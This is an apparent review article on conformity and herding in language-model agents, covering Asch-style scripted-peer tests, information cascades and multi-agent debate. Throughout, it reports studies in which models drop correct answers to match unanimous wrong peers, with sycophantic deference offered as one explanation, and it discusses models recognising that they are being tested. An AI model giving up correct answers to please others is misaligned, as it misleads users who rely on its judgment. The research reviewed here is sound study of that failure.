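# Conformity and herding among language-model agents

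## What conformity is, and three explanations of it

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model reads messages, writes replies and sometimes operates tools on a person's behalf. When several agents work on one problem, each usually reads what the others have written, and its answer often moves toward theirs. Researchers call this conformity, a term from social psychology. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, measured it with 3,299 multiple-choice questions. One type of question lists walking directions and asks whether they lead back to the starting point. Suppose a model first answers such a question correctly on its own. It then gets the same question after six other agents have all named the same wrong option, and it switches to their answer.

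How often this happens varies widely between models. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave wrong answers to 24.4% of the questions it had answered correctly alone. The figure was 95.3% for Qwen2-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, and 9.2% for Meta's Llama3.1-70B. These are older models, but *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) also found conformity in all six of the current models it tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

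A peer is another agent, real or invented by the experimenter, whose answer the tested agent sees. An agent conforms when it changes its answer toward that of its peers. Conformity includes both harmful revisions, from a correct answer to a wrong one, and beneficial revisions, from a wrong answer to a correct one. When Weng and colleagues had the six peers give the right answer, Qwen2-7B corrected its answers to 98.7% of the questions it had got wrong alone, so it followed the group almost every time, whether the group was right or wrong.

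### What an agent sees of its peers

Weng and colleagues wrote the answers of the six agents in this experiment without running any of them, using 21 stock phrases such as "I'm going with" and "I believe" around the chosen option. In a scripted-peer test like this one, a model answers after reading peer answers that the experimenter wrote. Its only information about its peers is the text in its prompt, the input it receives before replying, so it cannot check where the answers came from. Agents that run together also communicate through prompts, since the software pastes one agent's message into the prompt of the next.

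Rajasekaran and Vasileiou print their prompt in full. It shows a sentence with a blank and four words to choose from. It then gives the number of answers from other participants and lists them one per line, each with a label such as "Participant 1". In one item, hikers climb toward a view that the missing word describes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol preferred "breathtaking" and never chose "spectacular" in 100 trials on its own. It chose "spectacular" in 9 of 100 trials when one participant had chosen it, in 99 when two had, and in all 100 when five had. Neither word is a mistake, so this is a clear case of conformity without error.

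Each of those lines could affect the model's answer in three ways. "Participant 1: spectacular" is evidence, because somebody who considered the question chose that word. It is also a social cue, because it shows another party's position, which the model can agree or disagree with. And it is a string of characters in the prompt, close to where the model must write its own answer. A prompt with five participants contains five of each, and a change in the model's answer does not show which kind of influence caused it.

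### Asch's lines and two kinds of influence

Solomon Asch, a psychologist at Swarthmore College, devised the experiment that most of these tests imitate and first reported it in 1951. *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) describes the full version, which had 123 male students as subjects. Each student sat in a classroom with other young men who, unknown to him, were working for Asch. The group had to say which of three lines on one card was the same length as the line on another. They answered aloud in seat order, with the student next to last. On 12 of the 18 comparisons, called the critical trials, everyone else gave the same wrong answer, which was off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. Students who judged the lines alone were right more than 99% of the time.

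The students gave wrong answers on 36.8% of the critical trials, according to *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023). The paper also cites a meta-analysis of 44 close replications, in which the average was 25%. In their own replication at the University of Bern, Franzen and Mader found 33%, and 25% when correct answers earned money. These are shares of answers, not of people. Weng and colleagues confuse the two in an appendix, where they write that about 37% of participants conformed at least once. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, an article on how social psychology retells its classic studies, puts that share at about 75% and notes that roughly 68% of the answers on critical trials were independent.

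Asch, whose experiment made the word "conformity" famous, warned that to speak of a tendency to conform is "a restatement, in the guise of an explanation" of what the observer has already seen. The warning also applies to language models. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* defines conformity in humans as adjusting one's behaviour, opinions and attitudes to the majority's, even where one holds a dissenting view. That definition refers to what a person privately thinks. An experimenter who tests a model has only its answers from before and after it saw its peers' responses, and the difference between them does not show why the answer changed.

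The standard account of why humans conform comes from *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), in which Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two kinds of influence. Informational influence leads a person to accept what others say as evidence about reality. Normative influence leads a person to meet others' expectations in order to win their approval or avoid their ridicule. Deutsch and Gerard remarked that the two commonly occur together and that both were strong in Asch's classroom. They thought a student with his eyes closed could safely have bet his life that a unanimous group was correct, and he was also sitting among acquaintances who could hear his answers.

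To separate the two, Deutsch and Gerard kept the peers' answers the same and changed the consequences of agreeing with them. Students who sat face to face with the confederates made an average of 7.08 errors in the group's direction over two series of 18 judgments. Students who sat behind partitions, pressed buttons to answer and saw the others' supposed choices as lights on a panel made 5.92. Another set of students worked behind the same partitions but were told that they were a team and that the five most accurate teams would win Broadway tickets. They made 12.47 errors, about twice as many as the students behind partitions who had no team or prize. Seven of the fifteen mentioned, unprompted, a sense of obligation to the group, and nobody in the condition without teams did. The separation is imperfect, because a teammate who wants the tickets may also seem a more careful judge, and because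 many students behind the partitions did not realise that they were anonymous. Still, the panel showed the same lights in both partitioned conditions, so the peers' answers cannot explain the difference in errors between them.

The idea of informational influence applies fairly easily to language models, but normative influence is harder to apply. In Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's experiment, every trial was a new conversation containing a single message, so the model had no reputation among the participants and would never meet them again. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou use the 1955 terms to label two settings of their experiment, and say they are not suggesting that a model feels social pressure. If a model does have something like a normative motive, it must have acquired it in training.

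### Herding and information cascades

Conformity is a change in one agent's answer, while herding is many agents making the same choice because they saw earlier choices. Agreement alone is not herding, which matters for language models because a hundred copies of one model may well give the same answer without seeing each other's. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, add that agents that share a model, prompt or retrieved document may be repeating a single piece of evidence when they agree.

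An information cascade, which is narrower still, is a run of choices in which each agent rationally ignores its own evidence and follows its predecessors. The idea comes from two 1992 economics papers, one by Abhijit Banerjee and one by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. Banerjee called it "herding", which has caused some confusion since. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains it with three people who decide in turn whether to adopt something of uncertain value. Each has a private hint that is right more often than wrong, and can see earlier people's choices but not their hints. Ann follows her hint. Bob can infer Ann's hint from her choice. If his own hint agrees with hers, he makes the same choice, and if it conflicts, he tosses a coin. If both adopt, Carol does best to adopt even if her own hint is unfavourable,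 because what she can infer from their two choices outweighs it.

From then on, the group stops learning, because Carol would have adopted whatever her hint was. The next person can't infer her hint from her choice, and so faces the same decision she did. A long line of people may adopt because of the first two people's hints alone, and they may be wrong even though the group as a whole had enough evidence to choose correctly. Cascades are also fragile, since a little new evidence can be enough to end one. Herding can also happen without a cascade. If everyone could see the earlier hints as well as the choices, the group would still end up behaving alike, but would settle on the correct option.

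### Three accounts of the same switch

The model answered the walking question correctly, then changed its answer after reading six wrong ones. There are three main explanations for this change.

Inference from others is the explanation that an agent conforms because it treats its peers' answers as evidence about what is true, useful or allowed. This is Deutsch and Gerard's informational influence applied to a program. Six answerers who worked separately and who each do better than chance are together a good guide, and nothing in the prompt indicates that one experimenter wrote all six answers. A model that took them for six honest attempts would reasonably switch to their answer, even though it is wrong. The same reasoning produces a cascade when many agents apply it in sequence.

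Sycophantic deference is the view that the agent agrees because training rewarded agreeing with or pleasing others. It is the closest counterpart to normative influence, but it requires only a habit learned from training on human approval, not a feeling of pressure. On this view, when six peers all give the same answer, the model gives it too because it is clearly the agreeable one, even if the model could work out the right answer. The explanation is weaker for peers than for users, because sycophancy usually means deference to the user's preference, and Hu and Qu treat it as a separate question from revision toward peers. Applying it to peers requires assuming that the habit extends to other agents, or that the model takes their answers as a sign of what the user would like to hear.

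In-context copying is the view that text in the prompt becomes more likely to appear in the output, no matter who is named as its writer. A language model continues text, and some of its internal components, called attention heads, can find an earlier passage and reproduce what came after it. Six lines that end in the same option make a seventh such line more likely. On this view, six lines from a log file should have much the same effect as six agents' answers.

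Each account predicts the switch, so the switch is not evidence for one over the others. In the second prompt, the wrong option gained six endorsements, six speakers and six appearances on the page at once. A larger majority does not separate the accounts either, because each added peer raises all three counts by one.

Asking a model why it conformed does not settle which explanation is right. Weng and colleagues questioned models about their choices in 514 cases where they had conformed. Llama3-70B acknowledged the influence of the others in 160 of its 254 cases, while Qwen2-72B did so in 7 of its 260. Since both models had conformed in every case, the gap probably has more to do with how they describe their own behavior than with why they switched.

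### Changing one ingredient at a time

A design like Deutsch and Gerard's, which holds everything fixed except one ingredient, can separate the accounts. Hu and Qu varied whether the peer answers had a speaker. In one version of their prompt, the model reads six lines of the form "Person 1: The answer is B." In another, it reads "The answer is B." six times, with no speaker. They also ran a re-ask control, which asks the model to double-check its answer without showing it any peer answers, to measure how often it changes its answer anyway. Across six open models, harmful revision occurred in 10.3% of initially correct cases in the re-ask control, 66.5% with the speakerless lines, and 57.4% with the lines from numbered people.

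Most of the effect in these models therefore does not depend on having somebody to defer to, which counts against sycophantic deference as the main cause. The models have only 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, though, and the result may not hold for the largest ones. It is also consistent with both of the other explanations, since a model could either copy a bare assertion or believe it. Hu and Qu suggest that models may read a repeated answer as evidence. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter has to keep the words the same and vary how much weight they deserve as evidence. The re-ask figure also matters for the opening case. Weng and colleagues had no such control and ran GPT-4o with some randomness in its replies, so part of its 24.4% may be answers that would have changed without peers.

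In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) independently varied how much the peers agreed and whether they were labeled as authorities. They counted harmful and beneficial revisions separately.

The three accounts can also be true together. Informational and normative influence are usually mixed in humans, and there is no reason to expect them to be more separate in models. The mixture may well differ between models and tasks. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct conformed more in the school and university subjects where it was less accurate (a correlation of -0.777 over 57 subjects). Inference predicts this, since an agent with weak evidence of its own should rely more on others. Peers who sounded confident raised conformity in every model, which also fits. But peers who sounded uncertain also raised it in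 Mistral and Qwen2, which does not fit, because their answers should count for less. Instruction tuning, the stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, lowered conformity in all the models compared, although a habit of pleasing others that arose at that stage should have raised it. These models also date from before 2025, and the pattern may have changed since.

GPT-6 Sol's choice of words for the mountain view shows how the explanations can combine in a current model. Two peers were enough to move it from "breathtaking" to "spectacular", but ten peers who all said "obstructed" did not move it once in a hundred trials. If copying worked equally on any repeated word, "obstructed" should have become at least slightly more common. Copying might still decide between two words that are already plausible to the model. Inference might too, because ten participants are weak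 evidence for a word that makes the sentence nonsensical.

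## Tests with scripted peers

### From two answers to a rate

Scripted-peer tests differ in how they obtain the two answers they compare. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, the model first answers a multiple-choice question and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. The next message shows it short statements from six peers with first names, such as "I go with (B)". The model then answers again, with its first answer still visible earlier in the conversation.

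Weng and colleagues instead use two separate conversations, one without the peers and one with them. *Conformity in Large Language Models* and Rajasekaran and Vasileiou do the same. The model in the second conversation has no earlier answer to give up, so a change of answer means that the two conversations produced different answers. A single conversation is closer to a debate, where an agent can usually read what it said before.

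Let t be the right answer, a₀ the answer the model gives alone and a₁ its answer after reading the peers. The two basic rates are:

harmful revision rate = P(a₁ ≠ t | a₀ = t)

beneficial revision rate = P(a₁ = t | a₀ ≠ t)

The vertical bar means "among the cases where". If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly on its own, then gets 15 of those 60 wrong after reading its peers' answers, its harmful revision rate is 25%.

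The change in accuracy over all 100 questions can be much smaller than the share of right answers lost. Weng and colleagues report both for the same answers. With six wrong peers, Gemma2-27B, an open model from Google, lost 39.7% of its right answers, and its accuracy changed by 22.8 percentage points. Llama3-70B lost 14.7% of its right answers, but its accuracy changed by only 2.2 points. It must also have corrected many wrong answers, although every peer was wrong. Conformity cannot explain those corrections, so ordinary instability probably explains some of the 14.7% loss too.

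A model that changes a correct answer to a wrong one may also choose a different wrong answer from the one its peers gave. *Conformity in Large Language Models* therefore counts only final answers that match the peers' as conformity. On two of its question sets, one about obscure facts and one about counting objects, many answers were neither correct nor the same as the peers'.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou do without a right answer. They ask each question 100 times without peers and 100 times with them, and subtract:

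Δₙ = sₙ − s₀

Here sₙ is the share of trials in which the model chooses the peers' word when n peers have chosen it, and s₀ is the share when there are no peers. If the model sometimes chooses that word on its own, s₀ already includes those choices, so they do not count as conformity.

### How many peers there are, and whether they agree

*Conformity in Large Language Models* tested four small models from 2024 (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B and Gemma2-9B) by showing them the same answer from between one and nine peers. Conformity grew with the number of peers on factual, commonsense and political questions. In a control with Llama-3-8B, each peer gave a randomly chosen wrong answer, and adding peers barely affected the model's accuracy, which shows that the amount of peer text was not the cause. Adding one peer with a different wrong answer to an otherwise unanimous group reduced conformity,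 most clearly for Llama-3 and Gemma2.

Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, used pictures, as Asch's original experiment did. They tested twelve open models that can read images, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Ovis families. Each model saw a reference line, a coloured square or a box of dots, and had to say whether A or B matched it. They kept only images on which the model, without peers, gave the right letter with probability 1. They then introduced up to ten peers who named the wrong letter. Since the model could reply only with a single letter, they read the probability of each letter from its output scores.

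In most of the models, the probability of choosing the wrong letter kept rising as peers were added, and in some it came close to 1. In a few of the larger models, it levelled off after three or four peers, as it does in people. Bellina and colleagues also varied the share of peers who were wrong in tests of Qwen2.5 32B. Conformity fell markedly when a fifth of the peers gave the right answer, and almost disappeared when half did.

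BenchForm, the benchmark of Weng and colleagues, gives the model a history with its peers. In the trust protocol, the peers answer correctly in five earlier rounds and wrongly in the last one. The doubt protocol reverses this, with wrong answers in the earlier rounds and correct ones in the last. Nobody tells the model which answers were right, so it has to judge its peers by its own knowledge. Weng and colleagues averaged the results for the largest model in each of five series: GPT-4o, Llama3-70B, Llama3.1-405B, Gemma2-27B and Qwen2-72B. When wrong peers had no history with them, these models lost 23.5% of their right answers. They lost 31.3% under trust and 47.2% under doubt.

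Weng and colleagues call all three figures conformity rates, but the name does not fit the doubt protocol. In that protocol, the peers' last answer is the right one, which the model also gave alone. A model that now answers wrongly disagrees with their last answer, so the 47.2% measures something closer to distrust.

The same caution applies to their result on majority size. Llama3-70B's rate fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when the majority shrank from six peers to three, but this happened under doubt. The other three peers, unlike the majority, were right in the earlier rounds and wrong in the last. Llama3-70B kept more of its right answers when fewer peers supported them, presumably because fewer peers had a bad record. The drop shows that a group's history affects the model's answers, but not that the model follows larger majorities more often.

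In one case, Qwen2-72B's rate rose instead, from 30.0% to 39.9%, when one of the six peers disagreed with the others. Weng and colleagues attribute the rise to the trust protocol, but elsewhere they give 30.0% as the rate for the doubt protocol and 30.5% as the rate for trust. It is therefore unclear whether the dissenter made the model more trusting or more suspicious.

The evidence on group size for 2026 models comes from Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, who tested GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon from Google. When peers chose a word that the model also used on its own, but less often than its favourite, the share of that word rose by 22 points with one peer and by 49 points with ten. Increasing the group from five to ten peers changed the average by less than 3 points.

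GPT-6 Sol often conformed less to ten peers than to five. In one test, it chose between "composed" and "collected" to describe a surgeon during chaos in an emergency room. Without peers, it always preferred "composed". It chose "collected" in 60 of 100 trials after five peers had done so, but in only 10 of 100 after ten peers had. Conformity therefore does not always rise steadily with the number of peers, although it did in most of the small models that Bellina and colleagues tested.

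### Answers the model already finds plausible

A model conforms more readily when it was unsure to begin with. *Conformity in Large Language Models* tested this on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and measured confidence as the probability a model gave its chosen option before it saw any peers' answers. Each model's initial confidence was higher on questions where it never conformed than on those where it conformed at least once (p < 0.001). The same pattern appeared on open-ended questions, where the study estimated confidence from how consistent a model's repeated answers were.

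Bellina and colleagues found no such effect of confidence, but they did find a strong effect of difficulty. They made the colour task harder in ten steps by making the two colours more similar. For Qwen2.5 32B, conformity correlated very strongly with difficulty (rank correlation 0.97). In a regression across all the models, difficulty predicted conformity, but the model's output score for the right letter did not (p = 0.46).

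This is weak evidence against a role for confidence. The test included only images that the model got right with certainty when alone, so it left out the doubtful cases, where confidence should matter most. The measure was also poor, because Bellina and colleagues used only the score of the right letter, while a model's probability for A depends on the gap between its scores for A and B. The colours may have reflected the model's uncertainty better than the score did.

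Rajasekaran and Vasileiou varied plausibility more directly. They first had each model fill the blank in a sentence 100 times, which showed which words it used by itself. Another model then supplied words that the tested model had never used, at three distances in meaning from its favourite. Ten peers had these effects on average:

| The word the peers chose, against the model's favourite | Rise in its share with ten peers |
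|---|---|
| Another word that the model used in at least 5 of 100 trials | 49 points |
| An unused word with nearly the same meaning | 30 points |
| An unused word that shares part of the meaning | 24 points |
| An unused word with a very different meaning | 0 points |

For words that a model already used, the effect ranged from 33 points in Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 in Gemini 3.8 Flash. But no model shifted by more than 2 points on average toward a word with a very different meaning.

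Peers can move a model towards a word it has never chosen by itself. When the options were a near-synonym of the model's favourite word and a looser relative, neither of which it had ever written alone, ten peers moved the choice by 43 points. The effect seems to depend on the peers' word being a reasonable alternative to the other option. Peer agreement can also make a model less likely to choose a word. One model described an empty gallery as "deserted" in 43 of 100 trials alone, but in only 2 after five peers had chosen that word.

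The task cannot show that current models no longer give up clear answers. Swapping one near-synonym for another makes little difference, and the remote words often reverse the meaning of the sentence. A hard reasoning problem lies between these cases, because a wrong answer to it can look entirely plausible. The small models tested by Bellina and colleagues did abandon easy and certain judgments about colours. It is unknown whether the models of 2026 resist because they are better or because the words were absurd. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that a series of small, plausible steps could lead a model far from its own view, but they did not test this.

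*Conformity in Large Language Models* found that conformity dropped sharply after instruction tuning in Llama-3 and Gemma2, but only slightly in Mistral and Qwen2, which conformed little to begin with. In a related test, where a user rather than a group held a wrong belief about a trivia question, Llama-3-8B went along with the user in 63.2% of cases before instruction tuning and 25.2% after.

In-context copying may be part of the reason, since a base model has only learned to continue text. The comparison covers only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and it provides little evidence about the effects of the much longer training that companies now give their models. Outside researchers cannot repeat it on the six commercial models of 2026 because the base versions of those models are not public.

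### Whether peers mislead more easily than they correct

Conformity does more harm to a group of agents if peers cause errors more often than they correct them. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* tested for this imbalance on 2,500 questions with four open models from 2024: Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. It compared six unanimous peers with a mixed group of six, in which three gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Harmful revision rose from 15.6% with the mixed group to 62.9% with six wrong peers, an increase of 47.3 points. Beneficial revision rose from 32.7% with the mixed group to 51.5% with six right peers, an increase of 18.8 points.

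The mixed group is an uneven baseline for this comparison. Half of its members already give the right answer, so moving to six right peers only doubles their number. Each wrong answer has at most one supporter in the mixed group, so moving to six wrong peers is a much larger step. The gap between the final levels, 62.9% and 51.5%, is smaller. Qwen2.5-7B showed no such gap. It gave up 95.5% of its right answers when the peers were wrong and corrected 98.2% of its wrong answers when the peers were right.

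The questions also differ, because harmful revision involves questions the model could answer and beneficial revision involves questions it could not, which are probably harder. The paper suggests that this difficulty may limit how much peers can help. But a model needs no skill to adopt the letter that six peers have named, and models generally conform more on hard questions, so the difficulty could also make beneficial revision more likely.

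Another of the paper's figures avoids the problem because it covers only questions that the models first got wrong. The models switched to their peers' answer 56.8% of the time when all six peers agreed on one wrong answer, and 51.5% of the time when all six gave the right answer. So on these questions, the models followed a unanimous group about equally often whether it was right or wrong.

The results of Weng and colleagues run counter to their paper's title. Of the seven models for which they give both rates, six followed right peers more often than they gave in to wrong ones. Qwen2-72B corrected 56.1% of its errors when the peers were right and lost 28.9% of its right answers when they were wrong. For Llama3.1-405B, the rates were 29.0% and 10.0%. The exception was Llama3.1-8B, which corrected 32.3% of its errors and lost 35.3% of its right answers. Some of the corrections may be lucky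 changes that would have happened anyway, but the comparison does not support the claim that models are generally easier to mislead than to correct. A more defensible conclusion is that these older models were poor at telling a right consensus from a wrong one. This is still a problem for a model that is usually right, because it has more right answers to lose than errors to correct.

### Why the rates differ so much

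The same model can conform often in one study and rarely in another. Gemma2-9B was one of the more conforming models in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, but in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* it was by far the most resistant, abandoning only 18.4% of its right answers when faced with six wrong peers. Mistral-7B resisted well in the first study but abandoned 61.3% of its right answers in the second. Qwen2-7B gave in almost every time in BenchForm but conformed little in *Conformity in Large Language Models*. Since the models were the same, differences in procedure must account for much of the variation.

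| Study | Models | Task | Own first answer visible | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Conformity in Large Language Models* | 4 open models, 7–9 billion parameters, 2024 | Exam, factual and opinion questions | No | Answers that match the peers'; for factual questions, only those the model got right alone |
| Weng and colleagues | 11 models, none newer than 2024 | Reasoning and language puzzles | No | Any wrong answer to a question the model got right alone |
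| *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* | 4 open models, 7–9 billion parameters, 2024 | Seven sets of multiple-choice questions | Yes | Any wrong answer to a question the model got right alone |
| Bellina and colleagues | 12 open models, 3–34 billion parameters | Choice between two pictures | No | Probability of the wrong letter |
| Rajasekaran and Vasileiou | 6 commercial models, 2026 | Missing word in a sentence | No | Rise in the share of the peers' word |

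The choice of measure matters most for unstable models. Mistral-7B lost 61.3% of its right answers when the peers were unanimously wrong, but it also lost 51.7% with the mixed group, in which the right answer had the most support. Only a small part of the 61.3% can therefore be due to unanimous wrong peers. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* also ran a version where all six peers said they were unsure and named no answer. Llama-3.1-8B still changed 44.0% of its answers, while Qwen2.5-7B changed 7.4%, so the same raw revision rate would mean different things for these two models.

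Small changes to the prompt can have a large effect on how often a model conforms. In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, models conformed more when peers' answers were phrased conversationally, as in "My answer is Kings", than when they were given as the bare word "Kings". Models conformed substantially less when the prompt used a single sentence to say that all earlier participants had chosen an option, instead of listing each participant's answer on a separate line. Describing the peers as experts, or as members of the model's own group, also changes the rate of conformity.

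Most of these tests also give the model little opportunity to reason. When *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* told its models to reason step by step, harmful revision under six wrong peers fell from 63.9% to 36.5%, but the models also corrected fewer of their own errors. (These figures pool the versions with and without a peer in a senior role, so the starting point is slightly higher than the one given earlier.) Asking the models to reconsider after their second answer also reduced both harmful revision, to 41.2%, and beneficial revision under six right peers, from 52.7% to 33.4%, largely because the models went back to their first answers.

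Weng and colleagues tested a prompt to double-check on two models, and it had opposite effects. Under the trust protocol, Llama3-70B's rate fell from 44.4% to 22.8%, while Qwen2-72B's rose from 30.5% to 45.0%. Many current models reason before answering by default. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou kept the default reasoning settings throughout, so their results do not show how much reasoning protects a 2026 model from conformity.

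Together, these differences make it unsafe to read a gap between two studies' rates as progress or decline. Tests of current models support three findings: models still conform, they conform mainly toward plausible answers, and the first few peers have most of the effect. The findings on base models, on trust and doubt, and on harm versus benefit rest on tests of models from 2024.

### Whether the model recognises the test

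Asch's students did not know what he was studying, but a language model has probably read about his experiment many times. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) raises this as a general objection to simulations of social behaviour. PIMMUR stands for six conditions that such simulations should meet, and scripted-peer tests usually fail two of them. One is that agents should interact with one another instead of reading opinions the experimenter has written. The other is that agents should not know the hypothesis, since a model that recognises the experiment may produce the result it has read about.

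The paper gave six models from 2026 the instructions from 576 published simulations and asked them to infer the purpose of each one. They were right in 65.2% of cases overall, and in about 84% for the 34 studies on conformity and peer influence. In an earlier round on 39 papers, older models were right in 50.8% of cases, so the problem of models recognizing an experiment's purpose may be growing as models improve.

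The paper then repeated a 2025 herding experiment by Cho, Guntuku and Ungar. In the original, the model reads a count of how many other agents chose each option. In the new version, it talks for four turns with agents instructed to favour a certain option, and has to infer the group's view from the conversation. Across 2,152 questions, the model switched its answer less often in the new version, and in some configurations the herding disappeared. The odds of a switch were 1.54 times as high in the original. If 40% of answers had switched in the original, for instance, about 30% would have switched in the new version.

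This reduction is real, but it does not show that recognition caused the original effect, because the new version both hid the experiment's purpose and made the group's opinion harder to read. A model that treats its peers' answers as evidence should move less when it is unsure what they think, and a model that copies should move less when the prompt no longer presents the answer as a simple count. The re-test also used only GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model. A different experiment in *The PIMMUR Principles*, on whether agents' friendships settle into the patterns that a classic theory predicts, tested the changes separately. Hiding the theory lowered the share of such patterns by 26 percentage points, while adding conversation alone made hardly any difference. So recognition can distort a result, but nobody has shown that it does so in conformity experiments.

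The recognition figures are also limited, because a model that can name an experiment when asked about it may not recognize it while choosing between "composed" and "collected". Even if it does, the direction of the effect is hard to predict. Asch's study is famous both because people gave in and as a lesson about standing by one's own judgment, so recognizing it could make a model either more or less likely to conform.

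Some of the results are also hard to explain by recognition alone. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's prompts resemble Asch's experiment equally whether ten participants choose "obstructed" or "spectacular", so a model playing the conforming subject should have gone along with both. Recognition might instead explain why conformity sometimes falls. GPT-6 Sol may have followed ten peers less often than five because ten identical answers look more staged, but this is a guess that no one has tested.

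The objection is serious for claims that models conform as people do, such as Bellina and colleagues' statement that the patterns are "strikingly similar to humans". It matters less for studies that only ask how a group of machines behaves, and *The PIMMUR Principles* itself exempts these. If an agent drops a right answer because the prompt resembles a psychology textbook, that answer is still lost. Software that collects agents' answers and pastes them into another agent's prompt can also look much like a scripted-peer test.

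The re-test casts doubt on whether the measured rates apply to agents in long discussions, where peers give reasons and express hesitation, and nobody reports how many hold each opinion. An experiment that disguised its purpose but kept the peers' answers as plain as before could show how much of the difference is due to models recognizing the test.

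## Agreement in multi-agent debate

In a multi-agent debate, any agent can change its answer, whereas the peers in a scripted-peer test give the same answers whatever the tested model does. A debating agent that switches from a right answer to a wrong one therefore adds to the support the other agents see for the wrong answer in the next round.

### How a debate works

Most later experiments follow the procedure that Du, Li and colleagues described in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023):

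1. Each agent answers the question on its own and explains its reasoning.
2. Software pastes the other agents' responses into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated answer, with the others' reasoning as "additional advice".
3. The agents repeat this exchange for a fixed number of rounds, often two or three.
4. The answer that most agents give in the last round becomes the group's answer.

The agents are usually copies of one model, and their first answers differ because text generation involves some randomness. They settle on a final answer by vote, whereas an older safety proposal, also called debate, has AI systems argue in front of a judge.

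Du and colleagues reported that debate improved accuracy on arithmetic and strategic reasoning, though their results are dated because they used models from 2023. The agents may have caught each other's mistakes, but the procedure also gives each agent several attempts at the question and then takes a vote. Repeated attempts and voting could each raise accuracy even if no agent saw another's answer, so later experiments tried to measure the effect of the exchange itself.

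### Right answers lost in debate

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, compared agents' majority vote before a debate with their vote after two rounds. They tested ten different groups of three agents, drawn from GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, all older models. On CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, the vote was less accurate after debate in all ten groups, by 0.8 to 8.0 percentage points. Accuracy also fell in seven groups on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and in four on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The largest loss was on MMLU, where a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. Many of the smaller differences are within the margin of error, since each run used only 100 questions per set.

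Agents changed answers from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. This could occur even if right answers were no easier to dislodge than wrong ones, because agents that are usually right have more right answers to lose. For example, if an agent gets 80 of 100 questions right, then switches a tenth of its right answers to wrong ones and a tenth of its wrong answers to right ones, it loses eight right answers and gains two.

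Agents gave up right answers most often when neither of the other two agreed with them. Wynn and colleagues suspected sycophancy, so they wrote a new prompt that offered the agents a fixed payoff for each right answer and nothing for a wrong one, and told them to maximise the total. The prompt did not significantly reduce switches from right to wrong answers, and in many cases they increased. In Franzen and Mader's replication of Asch's experiment with human participants, by contrast, paying for right answers did reduce errors.

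The failure of the payoff prompt is weak evidence against sycophantic deference. A trained habit may survive an instruction to be correct, and a promised payoff is only another sentence in the prompt. An agent that treats its peers' answers as evidence would also keep switching, because following the majority may look like the best way to earn the payoff. The experiment also had no re-ask control, so an unknown share of the switches would have happened without peers.

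### How much of the gain comes from voting

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with a vote on the agents' first answers. Each group consisted of five copies of either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B, tested on seven sets of questions. A single Llama agent averaged 62.0% accuracy, a vote among five first answers reached 72.4%, and the best of nine versions of debate reached 69.9%. For Qwen, the figures were 72.1%, 76.9% and 73.8%.

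Debate was less accurate than voting for Qwen because of a single set of arithmetic problems, on which voting was 99% accurate and the same version of debate was 76% accurate. On the other six sets, the two methods were nearly equal, at 73.2% for voting and 73.4% for debate. These results support the claim that voting provides most of the benefit more strongly than they support the claim that debate does harm.

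Some of the advantage that earlier studies found for debate may be due to how answers were scored. Choi and colleagues tested Qwen agents on GSM8K problems. When they extracted final answers with Du and colleagues' earlier method, debate beat voting by 75.3% to 67.0%. When they told the agents to write the final answer in a fixed format, voting won by 94.0% to 88.7%. If the software can't read a correct first answer but can read the same answer after debate, debate appears to have corrected an error.

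### Why debate can leave beliefs unchanged on average

To explain why debate adds so little, Choi and colleagues built a mathematical model of it. Each agent has a count for every possible answer, and the probability that it gives an answer is that answer's share of its total count. In each round, the agent looks at the answers from the round before and adds one to the matching count for each of them. With a for the count of the right answer and b for all the wrong ones together, the agent's belief in the right answer is:

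p = a / (a + b)

Suppose that n answers come in and c of them are right. The new belief is:

p′ = (a + c) / (a + b + n)

If each incoming answer is right with probability p, then c is np on average. Since a equals p(a + b), the average new belief is p(a + b + n) / (a + b + n), which equals p. The belief is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value.

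For example, an agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one has a belief of 0.6. If it has four peers, each right with probability 0.6, they add 2.4 right votes on average, and 5.4/9 is again 0.6. In any single debate, the belief will move. It rises to 7/9, or about 0.78, if all four peers are right, and falls to 3/9 if all four are wrong. These movements cancel out over many debates. (In the paper, an agent also counts its own previous answer, which makes the average 6/10 and changes nothing.)

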